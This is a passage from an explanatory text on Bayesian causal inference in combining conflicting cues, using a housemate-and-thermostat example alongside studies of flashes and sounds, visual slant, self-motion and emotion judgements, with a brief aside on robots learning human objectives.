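In model selection, the housemate decides which structure is more probable and uses only that structure's estimate. In probability matching, the housemate picks a structure at random, and the chance of picking a single source equals the probability that there is a single source.

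| | Small conflict: source of the actions | Small conflict: source of the words | Large conflict: source of the actions | Large conflict: source of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly one source | 20.4 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Certainly two sources | 20.1 | 21.7 | 18.3 | 24.5 |
| Model averaging | 20.4 | 20.7 | 18.4 | 24.3 |
| Model selection | 20.4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 24.5 |

A housemate who matches probabilities would use the first row on 82 per cent of evenings like the first day and the second row on the other 18 per cent. After the large conflict, they would use the first row only 4 per cent of the time.

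Which rule is best depends on how bad different mistakes are, which statisticians express as a loss function. The usual choice is squared error, under which a room that is 2 degrees off is four times as bad as a room that is 1 degree off. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is always the mean of the posterior, which is what model averaging calculates. Körding and colleagues also assume that an error of a given size is equally bad whether there was one source or two, so the number of sources matters to the observer only through its effect on the estimate.

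Shams and Beierholm point out that the observer sometimes does care whether there were one or two sources, because an experimenter asks or because the right answer matters for some other reason. Model selection gives the most probable answer and an estimate consistent with it. A housemate who has just told the person "you obviously mean two different things" would find it odd to then mix in an estimate that assumes one wish. However, model selection is somewhat less accurate. For the temperature behind the words in the small conflict, its expected squared error is 1.36, compared with 1.32 for model averaging.

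The disadvantage of model selection is greater near the tipping point, because the estimate jumps there. With the dial at 20, a housemate who uses model selection estimates the temperature behind the words as 21.0 degrees if the request is for 25.0, but 23.8 if it is for 25.1. With model averaging, the estimate is about 22.4 in both cases. Lee and colleagues averaged over the visible objects for the same reason. When two objects were about equally probable, a tiny change in the sound could change which one was more probable, and selecting that object would make the estimated direction jump.

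But a compromise can also be a temperature that the person probably doesn't want. As *Setting up for failure* (2025) notes for sights and sounds, the posterior typically has two peaks when the cues are far apart, one for each causal structure. Suppose the dial is at 20 and the request is for 26. The probability of a common cause is then 0.33, and the posterior for the temperature behind the words peaks near 21.3 and again near 24.5. Model averaging gives 23.4, which is less probable than either peak. Choosing 23.4 is sensible if the housemate wants to avoid a large error. If every wrong temperature were equally useless, the housemate should choose the higher peak, at 21.3. This peak belongs to the less probable structure, but it is higher because two cues to a single wish leave less doubt about the temperature.

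Probability matching is harder to justify by any such loss. In an example from Wozny and colleagues, a green light comes on 70 per cent of the time and a blue one 30 per cent. Always guessing green is right 70 per cent of the time, but guessing green on 70 per cent of trials and blue on the rest is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In the small conflict, a housemate who matches would be right about the number of sources 71 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for one who always chooses the more probable number. The matcher's expected squared error for the temperature behind the words would be 1.54, the highest of the three rules.

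### Evidence that many people match

Wozny and colleagues nevertheless found that matching described most people best. They put five loudspeakers behind a cloth screen, 6.5 degrees apart, and played short bursts of noise while a projector flashed a blurred disk in front of the same speaker or another one. The 146 participants moved a cursor to where they had heard the sound and to where they had seen the light. They knew that the sound and the light could come from the same place or from different places.

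The three rules predict different patterns when a person makes the same judgement many times. With model averaging, reports of the sound's location cluster around one point, shifted somewhat toward the flash. With model selection, they form two distinct clusters, one where the sound was and one near the flash. Matching also produces two clusters, but less distinct ones, because even a person who thinks one source is very probable will occasionally answer as if there were two.

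The researchers fitted all three versions of the model to each person's answers, each with the same four free parameters. One version fitted clearly better than the others for 110 of the 146 people. Matching fitted best for 82 of them, averaging for 18 and selection for 10. Matchers made up 75 per cent of these 110 people and 64 per cent of all 146. The first figure fell only to 72 per cent when each person who selected could have their own threshold instead of a probability of one half.

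Wozny and colleagues suggest that matching may help people look for patterns. Someone who always chooses the more probable structure never finds out what would have happened if they had chosen the other, which could be a disadvantage in a changing world. Matching could also arise if the nervous system represents uncertainty by drawing samples and draws one per trial. Neither explanation follows from the data. In the model, matching is the same as selection with a threshold that changes at random on every trial, so people who select, but whose threshold or common-cause prior drifts over a 45-minute session, might also look rather like matchers.

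Other evidence casts doubt on matching as a general rule. Körding and colleagues had found single clusters in a similar task with 19 people, which fits averaging. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested the related idea that people choose each answer as often as it is likely to be correct. They showed every block of trials twice. A person who picks at random in this way should often give different answers to identical trials, especially hard ones, but practised observers were more consistent than that. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* disputes that people generally match in choices between rewards. It also describes "over-matching", in which people choose the better option more often than its share of the rewards but not every time. People who do this fall between selection and matching,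 but a comparison of only three rules has to assign them to one of the three.

The classification is also easy to misread. *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain* (Kayser and Shams, 2015) cites the experiment by Wozny and colleagues for the claim that many observers seem to average, but only 18 of the 110 did. All three rules use the same equations for the probability of a common cause, so evidence for matching is not evidence against causal inference. But if people match, a model's average answer can be a poor guide to what a person will say on a given occasion.

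### How one cue pulls on the other

When p_common is 1, the model becomes forced fusion. Bayes' rule then gives a common cause a probability of 1 whatever the cues are, so all three rules return ŝ_1 for both sources. If the housemate also has no prior expectation about the temperature, the term with μ disappears and the weights are the ones Cochran derived. When p_common is 0, the model keeps the cues separate.

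With any value in between, how much one cue influences the other depends on how far apart they are. In the table, the dial stays at 20 degrees while the request rises. The last two columns give the estimated temperature behind the action, first for a housemate who is certain of a common source and then for one who uses model averaging with a p_common of 0.8.

| Request | Probability of a common cause | Estimate with forced fusion | Estimate with model averaging |
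|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 20.08 | 20.08 |
| 22 | 0.82 | 20.45 | 20.39 |
| 24 | 0.66 | 20.82 | 20.57 |
| 26 | 0.33 | 21.18 | 20.46 |
| 28 | 0.07 | 21.55 | 20.20 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 21.92 | 20.11 |

Without any request, the estimate would be 20.10 degrees. Under forced fusion, each extra degree in the request raises the estimate by 0.18 degrees, without limit. Under model averaging, the increase over 20.10 grows until the request reaches about 24.3 degrees, then shrinks. The housemate practically ignores a request for 30 degrees. The increase equals the probability of a common cause multiplied by the difference between the one-source and two-source estimates. That difference grows linearly with the request, but beyond a certain point the probability falls much faster than the difference grows.

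Around the peak, the estimates for the two sources move towards each other without meeting, which Kayser and Shams call partial integration. After a request for 24, for example, the housemate estimates the temperature behind the action as 20.6 and the one behind the words as 21.6. A single pair of weights cannot describe this pattern. Körding and colleagues warn that the traditional method of measuring the weight people give each sense is therefore not enough to describe an observer who infers causes. Experiments with larger conflicts can test whether people's judgements follow the curve.

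### Two estimates for one thermostat

On the day of the large conflict, model averaging gives 18.4 degrees for the source of the actions and 24.3 degrees for the source of the words. The heating has only one setting, and the equations don't determine which estimate to use. This choice doesn't arise under forced fusion, which gives only one estimate.

In the laboratory, the instructions determine which cue a participant should report. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a simulation of an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which participants sometimes had to report where a sound was and sometimes where a flash was. The simulation takes the task as an input, along with the positions of the sound and the flash and the amount of visual noise. Changing only the task can change the simulated person's answer, and both answers can be correct.

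Nobody gives the housemate such an instruction. In the dinner case, 18.4 degrees is the better estimate if the heating is for the host, and 24.3 if it is for the guest. The model gives a probability of 0.96 that the words and the action have separate sources, but it doesn't identify the guest as the source of the words, which could just as well be a wish to be polite or what the host wanted an hour ago. Because the calculation treats preferences as the only alternative to noise, it would give the same 24.3 degrees if the host had been joking.

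## Discounting the outlying cue

If a host asks for 26 degrees as a joke, or the housemate mishears the request, the host still wants only one temperature, but what the housemate heard doesn't indicate what it is. These cases suggest an alternative to the causal inference model. The housemate can still assume a single source but allow that a cue is occasionally far off for reasons other than ordinary noise. Statisticians call such a cue an outlier.

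### Why normal noise forces a compromise

If the noise is normal, each cue pulls the estimate towards itself with a strength equal to its distance from the estimate divided by its variance, which is the slope of its log-likelihood. The estimate settles where the pulls balance. Leaving out the prior, that point is 19.6 degrees on the day of the large conflict. The words are 6.4 degrees away and pull with a strength of 6.4/4 = 1.6, and the dial is 1.6 degrees away and pulls with a strength of 1.6/1 = 1.6. If the person asks for 40 degrees instead, the words pull harder still, so the housemate cannot ignore even an absurd request.

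The normal distribution has very thin tails, so large errors are extremely improbable. Under a heavy-tailed distribution they are still rare, but not nearly as rare. An error of 14 degrees is then not much less probable than one of 13, so moving the estimate a degree closer to a distant cue hardly improves the fit. As a cue moves further away, its influence on the estimate first grows and then fades. In a 1973 paper, *Posterior expectations for large observations*, the statistician Philip Dawid gave conditions under which an observation loses all its influence as it becomes more and more extreme, leaving the observer with the prior.

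O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on this problem. They call the normal model's compromise unrealistic when it contradicts both pieces of evidence. With heavy-tailed models, the estimate typically moves towards one piece as the conflict becomes extreme, and the other is wholly or partly rejected. The rejected piece can also be the prior. Gagnon (2021) studies heavy-tailed priors in regression, which are meant to stop a mistaken expert opinion from skewing the results. A housemate with such a prior would give up the expectation of 21 degrees if the words and the dial both indicated 30.

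The proofs that O'Hagan and Pericchi review describe what happens in the limit as the conflict grows without bound. O'Hagan and Pericchi also warn that the results don't extend to models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. The thermostat example is simple enough to calculate directly.

### Words that may mean nothing

Suppose the housemate believes that the words are informative with a probability of 0.9. If so, the request scatters around the wanted temperature with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, as before. Otherwise it is equally likely to be anything between 10 and 30 degrees, whatever the person wants. The dial is always informative. With N(x_W; s, σ_W²) as the normal distribution around the wanted temperature s, the likelihood of the words is:

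p(x_W | s) = 0.9 × N(x_W; s, σ_W²) + 0.1 × 1/20

The flat second term makes the tail heavy. The pull of the words is now the normal pull multiplied by the probability that the words are informative, given that s is the wanted temperature. This pull is strongest when the request is a little over 4 degrees from s, and it is almost zero at 8 degrees.

To judge a request, the housemate first predicts what an informative one would be. On the day of the large conflict, the dial and the prior together indicate 18.3 degrees, so an informative request should be near that value, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The probability density at the requested 26 degrees is only 0.0004 per degree for an informative request, compared with 0.05 for an uninformative one. Weighting these densities by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a probability of 0.07 that the words are informative. On the day of the small conflict, the densities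 are 0.125 and 0.05, and the probability is 0.96.

The final estimate is then a weighted average of the estimate with the words (19.7 degrees) and the estimate without them (18.3 degrees): 0.07 × 19.7 + 0.93 × 18.3 = 18.4 degrees.

| | Small conflict | Large conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier model: probability that the words are informative | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Outlier model: wanted temperature | 20.4 | 18.4 |
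| Causal inference: probability of a common cause | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Causal inference: source of the actions | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| Causal inference: source of the words | 20.7 | 24.3 |

The outlier model's estimate is almost the same as the causal inference model's estimate for the source of the actions. Both are weighted averages of an estimate that uses the words and one that ignores them. They differ only in the distribution of requests assumed when the words have nothing to do with the dial. In the outlier model, all requests between 10 and 30 are equally likely, while in the causal inference model they cluster around 21, where most people's preferences are. This makes little difference at 26 degrees, where the densities are 0.05 and 0.042. If the housemate used the second distribution for uninformative words, and 0.8 instead of 0.9, the two estimates would be identical for every pair of cues.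 An experimenter who only asks people about the source of the actions therefore cannot tell which model they follow.

The flat distribution has to cover every request that could occur. With the dial at 18, the housemate almost completely ignores a request for 30. But a request for 31 is outside the range, so the model treats it as certainly informative, and the estimate jumps from 18.3 to 20.6. A distribution whose tails never end avoids this jump.

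The assumption that only the words can fail matters more. If the dial is just as likely to be uninformative, the large conflict leaves a probability of 0.60 that only the words are uninformative and 0.31 that only the dial is. The posterior then has peaks near 18.3 and 24.5 degrees, and its mean, 20.4, is an improbable temperature between them. Methods for rejecting outliers usually rely on many data points, so that the odd one stands out. Landy and colleagues point out that an observer with only a few cues often cannot tell which one is the outlier. The estimate of 18.4 depends on the housemate already believing that people misspeak more often than they mishandle a dial.

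### Ellipses that might be circles

In vision, we often have good reason to suspect one cue rather than another. A round plate seen at an angle forms an ellipse on the retina, and the flatter the ellipse, the steeper the plate appears to slant. This cue is right only if the object is round. The stereo cue, which is the difference between the two eyes' images, doesn't depend on the object being round, so a large conflict between the cues suggests that it isn't.

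In *Robust cue integration*, Knill (2007) tested whether people reason this way. He showed them ellipses filled with random dots and had them turn a line until it looked perpendicular to the surface. The stereo cue indicated a slant of 35 degrees for one group of eight people and 55 degrees for another. By stretching or squashing the figures, he created conflicts of up to about 25 degrees in either direction.

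The shape had the most influence when the figure was nearly circular, and its weight fell as the conflict grew. Knill could rule out the explanation that very flat ellipses are harder to measure, and so less reliable, by comparing the groups. A slightly squashed figure slanted at 55 degrees and a strongly squashed one slanted at 35 degrees formed almost the same ellipse on the retina. The conflict was about 4 degrees in the first case and 26 in the second, and people gave the shape weights of 0.41 and 0.15 respectively. The stereo cue is more reliable at the steeper slant, which on its own should have given the shape less weight in the first case.

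The weight given to the shape never fell to zero, but levelled off when the shape suggested a much steeper slant than the stereo cue did. Knill explains this by proposing that people expect two kinds of figure, perfect circles and other ellipses, and expect even the other ellipses to be fairly round. The shape is therefore still weak evidence of slant after a viewer decides that a figure is not a circle. Similarly, a housemate might think that an unreliable request is only vague, with a standard deviation of 6 degrees. The estimate after the large conflict would then be 18.6 degrees instead of 18.4, and the words would keep a small influence however far they were from the other evidence.

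Knill fitted this model to the average weights, using four free parameters for ten data points in each experiment. The model fitted well, and its estimates of the noise in judging an ellipse's shape matched earlier measurements. Its estimate of the expected share of ellipses that are not circles was 12 per cent in one experiment and 4 per cent in the other. The two figures should be equal if people bring the same expectations to both tasks, but both are quite uncertain.

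In Knill's model, only the shape cue can have a heavy tail. Girshick and Banks (2009), in *Probabilistic combination of slant information*, found that people can reject either the stereo or the texture cue to a surface's slant. They varied the conflict between the two cues. People averaged the cues when the conflict was small, but when it was large, one cue alone determined the slant they saw. *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*, a later study of the same problem, describes perception in this experiment as returning to the more reliable cue, but Girshick and Banks report that the rejected cue was not always the less reliable one.

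Girshick and Banks showed that heavy tails can explain both why people sometimes average cues and why they sometimes reject one. Heavy tails also make it less surprising that people sometimes reject the more precise cue, because a cue can be usually precise but occasionally badly wrong. An example is what we hear from someone who gives temperatures to the half degree but likes to joke.

### What happens to the rejected words

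Girshick and Banks also found that people did not have conscious access to the slant that each cue indicated by itself, even when they had rejected one of the cues. This fits a model in which the visual system discards the rejected cue, although it might instead calculate two slants and make only one available to consciousness.

People sometimes keep both cues. Knill gives the example of a photograph, in which perspective and shading suggest a scene with depth while the stereo cue indicates a flat page. A viewer can accept both because the page and the scene in the picture are different things. Someone reaching for the photograph orients their hand to the page while still seeing depth in the scene. Knill describes the model of Körding and colleagues as essentially the same as his own. Mathematically, both are mixtures of ways the cues could have arisen, but they assign the conflicting cue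 different meanings.

For the housemate, this difference is the 24.3 degrees in the last row of the table. Under the outlier model, a request for 26 is probably meaningless and gives no evidence of what anyone wants. Under the causal inference model, it is evidence of a second preference. That evidence is useful if a guest is coming but misleading if the host was joking.

A housemate could consider both explanations, but the request would hardly help to choose between them. The density at 26 is 0.05 if the request is meaningless and 0.042 if it reflects an unrelated preference. Someone who thought the two explanations equally probable beforehand would then give the first 54 per cent and the second 46 per cent. The host's tone of voice, or a fourth plate on the table, would be far better evidence.

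### Sources that are close but not identical

In the causal inference model, the two sources are either identical or unrelated. Landy and colleagues describe these options as a prior over pairs of sources. On a graph with the source of the words on one axis and the source of the actions on the other, this prior has an infinitely thin ridge along the diagonal, where the two sources are equal, and a broad hill everywhere else. Ernst's coupling prior has a wider ridge and no hill.

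Suppose each source still has a mean of 21 degrees and a standard deviation of 3, but the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 2, which gives a correlation of 7/9. After the small conflict, the housemate estimates the source of the actions as 20.2 degrees and the source of the words as 21.2. After the large one, the estimates are 18.9 and 22.5. In both cases the gap between the estimates is a little under half the gap between the cues. The estimate for the source of the actions is roughly what the housemate would get by lowering the reliability of the words from 1/4 to 1/8, because the words now differ from that source by both noise and the difference between the sources.

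The housemate can also keep the hill, which represents unrelated sources. If the widened ridge has a probability of 0.8 and the hill 0.2, the probability that the sources are related is 0.37 after the large conflict, compared with 0.04 when related sources had to be identical. A large conflict is much weaker evidence that sources are unrelated when related sources can differ. The estimates are then 18.5 and 23.7 degrees.

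A coupling prior suits words and actions that reflect nearly the same preference under slightly different conditions. For example, a person may name the temperature they would like for the whole evening, then set the dial for how they feel just after climbing the stairs. A yes-or-no judgment about whether the two cues share a source fits poorly here because the difference is one of degree. That judgment works better when the alternatives are distinct, such as when the request might have been about the bedroom. It also suits goals that can't be compared by distance, such as tea and coffee, since someone who asks for one and then picks up the other does not want something close to both.

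### Input that no hypothesis explains

The models so far give the housemate some way to account for an odd request. But a robot that learns what a person wants often has a fixed list of possible objectives and assumes that the right one is on it. If it isn't, keeping track of uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot only compares the objectives on the list with each other. Similarly, if someone turns the dial down because the boiler is noisy, a housemate who considers only temperatures will conclude that the person likes a cold room.

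Bobu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Their robot also estimates how well its available objectives can explain what the person does. If even the best one explains it poorly, the robot has little confidence in its interpretation and learns less from the input. They demonstrated the method on a robot arm, with people showing it how to move or physically correcting it during a task. The confidence acts much like a reliability, but a single correction can be enough to lower it, even without a second cue that conflicts.

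The drawback is that the robot learns least from the input that could reveal what is missing from its list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem. When the robot cannot explain a correction, the person guides it through a series of positions that illustrate the missing consideration, such as how close the arm is to a laptop. The robot learns to measure that consideration and adds it to its list.

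## What people do when signals disagree

If people average two cues, each cue should shift their judgment of the other more as the cues get further apart, but if they infer whether the cues share a cause, the shift should grow at first and then shrink. Experimenters have mostly tested this with flashes and sounds, because they can control exactly where each one occurs and how many degrees separate them. Separating a person's words from their actions by a known amount is much harder, and studies of feelings and goals have tested less of the theory.

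### Flashes and sounds at five positions

Körding and colleagues showed students a flash, played them a burst of noise, or did both at once. Each flash or noise lasted 35 milliseconds and came from one of five positions, 5 degrees apart. The students pressed one key to report where they saw the flash and another for where they heard the sound. Twenty students took part, but the researchers left out one who could hardly locate the sounds.

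The experimenters chose the two positions independently, so the flash and the sound could be up to 20 degrees apart. For each of the 25 combinations, they counted how often the students pressed each of the five keys for each sense, which gave them 250 numbers to explain. The causal inference model has four free parameters: the noise in vision, the noise in hearing, the spread of the prior and p_common. It accounted for 97 per cent of the variance. When the researchers fitted the parameters to half of the data, the model accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the other half, so the good fit did not come from too much flexibility. They report 56 per cent for forced fusion.

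The students heard sounds as slightly closer to the flash than they really were. In the fits to individual students, the noise had an average standard deviation of 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing. If students had always combined the two, they would have given vision more than nine tenths of the weight and heard the sound almost exactly where the flash was. But p_common averaged only 0.28, meaning that students expected separate causes more often than a shared one.

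With these averages, the model's equations give a 0.36 probability of a common cause when a student sees the flash 5 degrees to the right and hears the sound straight ahead. The flash then shifts the estimated position of the sound by 1.6 degrees, compared with 4.6 under forced fusion. If the student sees the flash 10 degrees to the right and hears the sound 10 degrees to the left, the gap is four times as large, but the probability falls to 0.08 and the shift to 1.2 degrees, compared with about 15 under forced fusion.

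Körding and colleagues also compared causal inference with several rival models, fitting each one separately to every student's answers. The table shows how much lower each rival model's log-likelihood was on average. A difference of 1 means the answers were 2.7 times less probable under the rival model, and a difference of 18 means about 66 million times less probable.

| Model | Average log-likelihood relative to causal inference |
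|---|---|
| Causal inference, reporting the average position | 0 |
| Causal inference, reporting the most probable position | −11 |
| Coupling prior with a flat background | −18 |
| Coupling prior alone | −22 |
| Always keep the cues separate | −25 |
| Always combine the cues | −311 |

The coupling prior alone resembles Ernst's proposal. The version with a flat background adds a constant probability that the positions are unrelated. Both fitted worse than a prior in which the positions are either identical or independent. That result may not carry over to words and actions, because the flash and the sound in this experiment often came from exactly the same place.

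Forced fusion fitted the data worst by far. The other rival models were much closer to one another in fit, and keeping the cues separate worked nearly as well as the coupling priors. The students in this experiment mostly treated the flash and the sound as separate.

Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, found the same order in a smaller experiment. Five people in a brain scanner located either a burst of noise or a cloud of dots. Causal inference accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in their answers, keeping the cues separate for 79 per cent, and forced fusion for 61 per cent. Because keeping the cues separate did almost as well as causal inference, an experiment that compares causal inference only with forced fusion is a weak test of it.

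The scans hinted at how people might do the calculation. Rohe and Noppeney used each person's fitted model to work out the separate, fused and final estimates, then looked for brain activity that tracked each. Activity in the early visual and auditory areas best matched the separate estimates. Further along, in a groove of the parietal lobe called the intraparietal sulcus, activity towards the back best matched the fused estimate and activity towards the front best matched the final one. No area matched only one kind of estimate, and the study had only five participants. But if the finding holds, the brain keeps the separate estimates as well as combining them, which would let people report either cue when asked.

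### Why a sound can seem to move away from a flash

If people infer causes, they should be able to report what they inferred. Körding and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which participants pointed a laser at the source of a sound and said whether the sound and a flash had the same cause. People reported a common cause less often as the distance between the sound and the flash grew, and the model accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in these reports.

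When participants reported one cause, they pointed close to the flash, as expected. Surprisingly, when they reported two, they pointed on average to a spot further from the flash than the sound really was, as if the flash had pushed the sound away. Neither averaging of any kind nor ignoring the flash would produce this shift.

Körding and colleagues explain the push as a selection effect. Suppose the flash is 5 degrees to the right, the sound comes from straight ahead, and the noise in hearing has a standard deviation of 7.6 degrees, the value they used for this experiment. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the participant sees the flash exactly where it is and reports two causes whenever they hear the sound more than 10 degrees away from it. This happens in 28 per cent of trials. The participant hears the sound too far to the left in nine out of ten of these trials, and the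 average error across all of them is 7.2 degrees to the left. In the remaining 72 per cent, the participant hears the sound an average of 2.8 degrees too far to the right. The errors average out to zero over all trials, but not within each group, because the participant's judgement about the causes depends on where they heard the sound.

The full model doesn't have a sharp 10-degree limit, but it produces the same sorting. It accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in the shifts, although the researchers took both noise values from other measurements and fitted only p_common and the spread of the prior. This result is better evidence for causal inference than the good fit in the first experiment, because the earlier models predicted only attraction.

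The same effect could mislead the housemate. Suppose they keep a diary of the evenings when the words and the dial seemed to reflect two different wishes. Even if there was only ever one wish, the diary would mostly record evenings when noise pushed the request and the dial setting apart. A reader would overestimate how badly this person's words match their actions.

### A fixed gap instead of a probability

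People might also use a fixed-gap heuristic, combining two cues whenever the gap between them is below a set cut-off, like one of the rules that Lee and colleagues tried in software. A housemate with a cut-off of 5 degrees would apply it to careful and vague speakers alike, while causal inference would allow a wider gap for the vague speaker.

An experimenter therefore has to vary the noise to tell the rules apart. Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018) did this for the sense of self-motion in *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*. They moved 11 people in one direction while a display showed motion in the same direction or up to 40 degrees away from it. The display had three levels of reliability. In some sessions, participants said whether the two directions were the same. In others, they said whether they had physically moved to the left or right of straight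 ahead, which didn't require them to say anything about causes.

People's answers would change with the noise even if they used a fixed cut-off, so a change alone doesn't show which strategy they used. The average cut-off in the fits was 26.5 degrees. Suppose the two directions are really 40 degrees apart. With the average noise values for movement close to straight ahead, someone using that cut-off would call the directions the same about 4 per cent of the time with the clearest display and about 15 per cent with the least clear one, because greater noise more often brings the two cues within 26.5 degrees of each other. Acerbi and colleagues therefore had to fit complete models of each strategy.

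The table shows the probability that each strategy was the most common one, corrected for differences that could be due to chance. The last column also uses trials in which participants had only one of the two cues.

| Strategy | "Same or different?" | "Left or right?" | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Fixed gap | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Ignore the gap | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

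Three different strategies come out best, depending on the column. The judgements of left and right could hardly have shown which strategy people used, because most of the conflicts were 20 degrees or less, and with cut-offs this wide all three strategies usually combine the cues. In the last column, 0.08 is the probability that people ignored the gap only when judging left or right, because the researchers had already ruled out that people ignored it when judging "same or different".

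The experiment gives good evidence that people take the gap into account, but only modest evidence about how. Acerbi and colleagues call the evidence for a fixed gap positive but not decisive. They suggest that people use an imperfect rule that happened to be closer to a fixed gap under these conditions. The evidence for causal inference increased when they added a version in which people match probabilities, but they warn that including more versions of one strategy than another can bias the comparison.

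A fixed gap would be consistent with the evidence that people weight cues by reliability. Someone could ignore the noise when deciding whether to combine two cues, then take it fully into account when combining them. In the thermostat example, a housemate might combine the cues only when they differ by less than 5 degrees, but then give a careful request more weight than a vague one.

### When the assumptions about noise are wrong

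A poor fit can also come from the model's other assumptions. To keep the mathematics easy, the standard equations assume that the noise is the same everywhere and that the prior is a normal distribution. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, tested these assumptions with 15 people, who each completed 3,000 trials. Participants located a flash alone, a sound alone, or one of the two when they occurred together, and in other trials they judged whether the flash and the sound were in the same place.

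The standard model failed even on trials with only one sense. People's answers were much less scattered when a flash or sound was straight ahead than when it was off to the side, and they reported flashes as closer to the centre than they were. Liu and colleagues let the noise and the prior take almost any smooth, symmetrical shape and estimated both from the answers. The estimated noise rose steeply just off the centre, then levelled off, and the estimated prior had a sharp peak straight ahead and broad tails. When the researchers used these shapes for the trials with both senses, the model again fitted far better than the standard one.

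Changing the decision rule made less difference than changing the shape of the noise or the prior. Matching probabilities and model averaging fitted about equally well, and model selection consistently fitted worst. This weakens any conclusion about decision rules that relies on assuming constant noise. For example, if hearing is noisier off to the side, someone who infers causes correctly should accept a larger gap there. A researcher who assumed constant noise might conclude from the varying gaps that this person was not following Bayes' rule.

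Liu and colleagues' results show that rejecting the standard equations doesn't mean rejecting causal inference in general. They don't resolve the question that Acerbi and colleagues left open, because Liu and colleagues did not compare causal inference with a fixed gap.

They also found that both senses were noisier when the flash and the sound came together. The standard deviation was about 1.1 times as large for vision and 1.6 times as large for hearing, perhaps because people had to divide their attention. This is a problem for the usual test of averaging, which uses measurements of each sense alone to predict what happens when people use both.

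This increase in noise might help explain why the people Meijer and colleagues tested gave vision too much weight. If two senses are equally reliable alone but their noise increases by these amounts when they are combined, vision should get a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.5. However, the combined estimate should then have a standard deviation about 29 per cent larger than the formula predicts, and Meijer and colleagues found the predicted precision. The increase in noise may be specific to certain tasks.

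### What changes the common-cause prior

The values of p_common that fit people's answers vary a lot between experiments and don't simply reflect how often the cues match. The flash and the sound were in the same place in about a fifth of the combinations used by Körding and colleagues, but the average fitted value was 0.28. In Rohe and Noppeney's experiment, they were in the same place in a quarter of the combinations, and the average was 0.48. In the experiment on self-motion, the directions matched in a fifth of trials, and the average was 0.56. Acerbi and colleagues point out that, unlike noise, p_common can't be checked against an independent measurement. The same is true of the 0.8 in the thermostat example, which is the housemate's belief.

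People seem to use what they know about the situation. *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* (Mazzi, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people more readily combine a voice with a body when the speaker is addressing them. In the communicative condition, a woman in a video raised her head, looked at participants and said an Italian word. In the other condition, participants saw a still picture of her looking down and heard her make a meaningless "a" sound. The researchers presented the voice and the image in the same place or 9 or 18 degrees apart, then asked participants to locate one of them. To make the conversation feel real, they told participants that the woman was connected to them live and asked them to guess the theme linking her words.

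In the first experiment, with 34 people, the picture shifted where participants heard the voice by about the same amount in both conditions. The fitted models suggested that two differences cancelled out. The common-cause prior was 0.08 higher when the woman addressed the participant, which should increase the shift. But the meaningless sounds lasted half a second instead of about one and a half, which made them harder to locate. People give less weight to a voice that is hard to locate, so the shorter sounds increased the picture's influence in the condition with the lower prior.

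Mazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with another 34 people and sounds of equal length. The difference in auditory noise was no longer significant. The picture now influenced the voice more when the woman addressed the participant, and the prior was 0.11 higher. The researchers had predicted this change, which makes it more convincing than the first result alone.

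The two conditions still differed in more than whether the woman was addressing anyone, since only one had movement, words and a guessing game. Mazzi and colleagues accept this because real conversations also differ from background noise in all these ways, but the experiment therefore cannot show which feature raised the prior.

Causal inference fit the data much better than forced fusion in both experiments. The researchers then tested two stronger alternatives, one in which people combine the cues at random and one in which they combine them only when the gap between them is below a fixed cut-off. The fixed cut-off model fit best in both experiments. In the second experiment, the cut-off was 1.8 degrees wider when the woman addressed the participant. The first experiment showed no clear difference in the cut-off, so whether it shows a greater readiness to combine the cues depends on which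 model one accepts.

The two models made nearly identical predictions and accounted for the same share of the variance, about 95 per cent. The participants whose cut-off widened most were also largely those whose p_common rose most. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that people use a heuristic that closely approximates causal inference. But their models differ in more than whether the cut-off depends on noise. The fixed-gap model uses either the fused estimate or the separate one, while the causal inference model averages the two. The fixed-gap model may have done better because people don't average, rather than because they ignore the noise. Testing a causal inference model that selects one estimate instead of averaging (model selection) would have separated these explanations. The picture was also always equally sharp, which left little variation in noise for a flexible cut-off to respond to.

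Although this experiment was described in terms of communication, it measured where a voice seemed to come from, not what the speaker wanted. A listener can be certain that a voice and a face belong to the same woman but unsure whether her words and expression reflect the same wish. A high prior probability that the voice and face have a common cause therefore doesn't imply a high prior probability that the words and expression do.

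### Cues to what someone feels

Zaki's example of the sobbing Olympic champion is closer to the housemate's problem, since the hidden quantity is a feeling, but Zaki considered only averaging. Ong, Zaki and Goodman modelled the idea mathematically in *Affective cognition* (2015). They showed people characters who won different amounts of money in a simple game of chance, and asked how the characters felt. Sometimes people knew the amount, sometimes they saw a face, and sometimes they had both. The researchers used Bayes' rule to predict the judgements based on both cues from the judgements based on each cue alone, and the predictions were close. This extends cue combination from positions to emotions. But in their model, the winnings cause the emotion that the face expresses, with no second source, such as bad news from home just before the game. The result supports the idea that people combine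 cues to a feeling, but the study didn't test whether they stop combining them when the conflict is large.

That test would be harder to design than the one with flashes and sounds, because there is no obvious way to measure the conflict between a frown and a large win in degrees. An experimenter would first have to measure how surprising each face is after each outcome. They could then ask people how the character feels about the money and whether something else might be on the character's mind. If people infer causes, a very surprising face should have little effect on the first answer and a large effect on the second.

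### When the words change the action that people see

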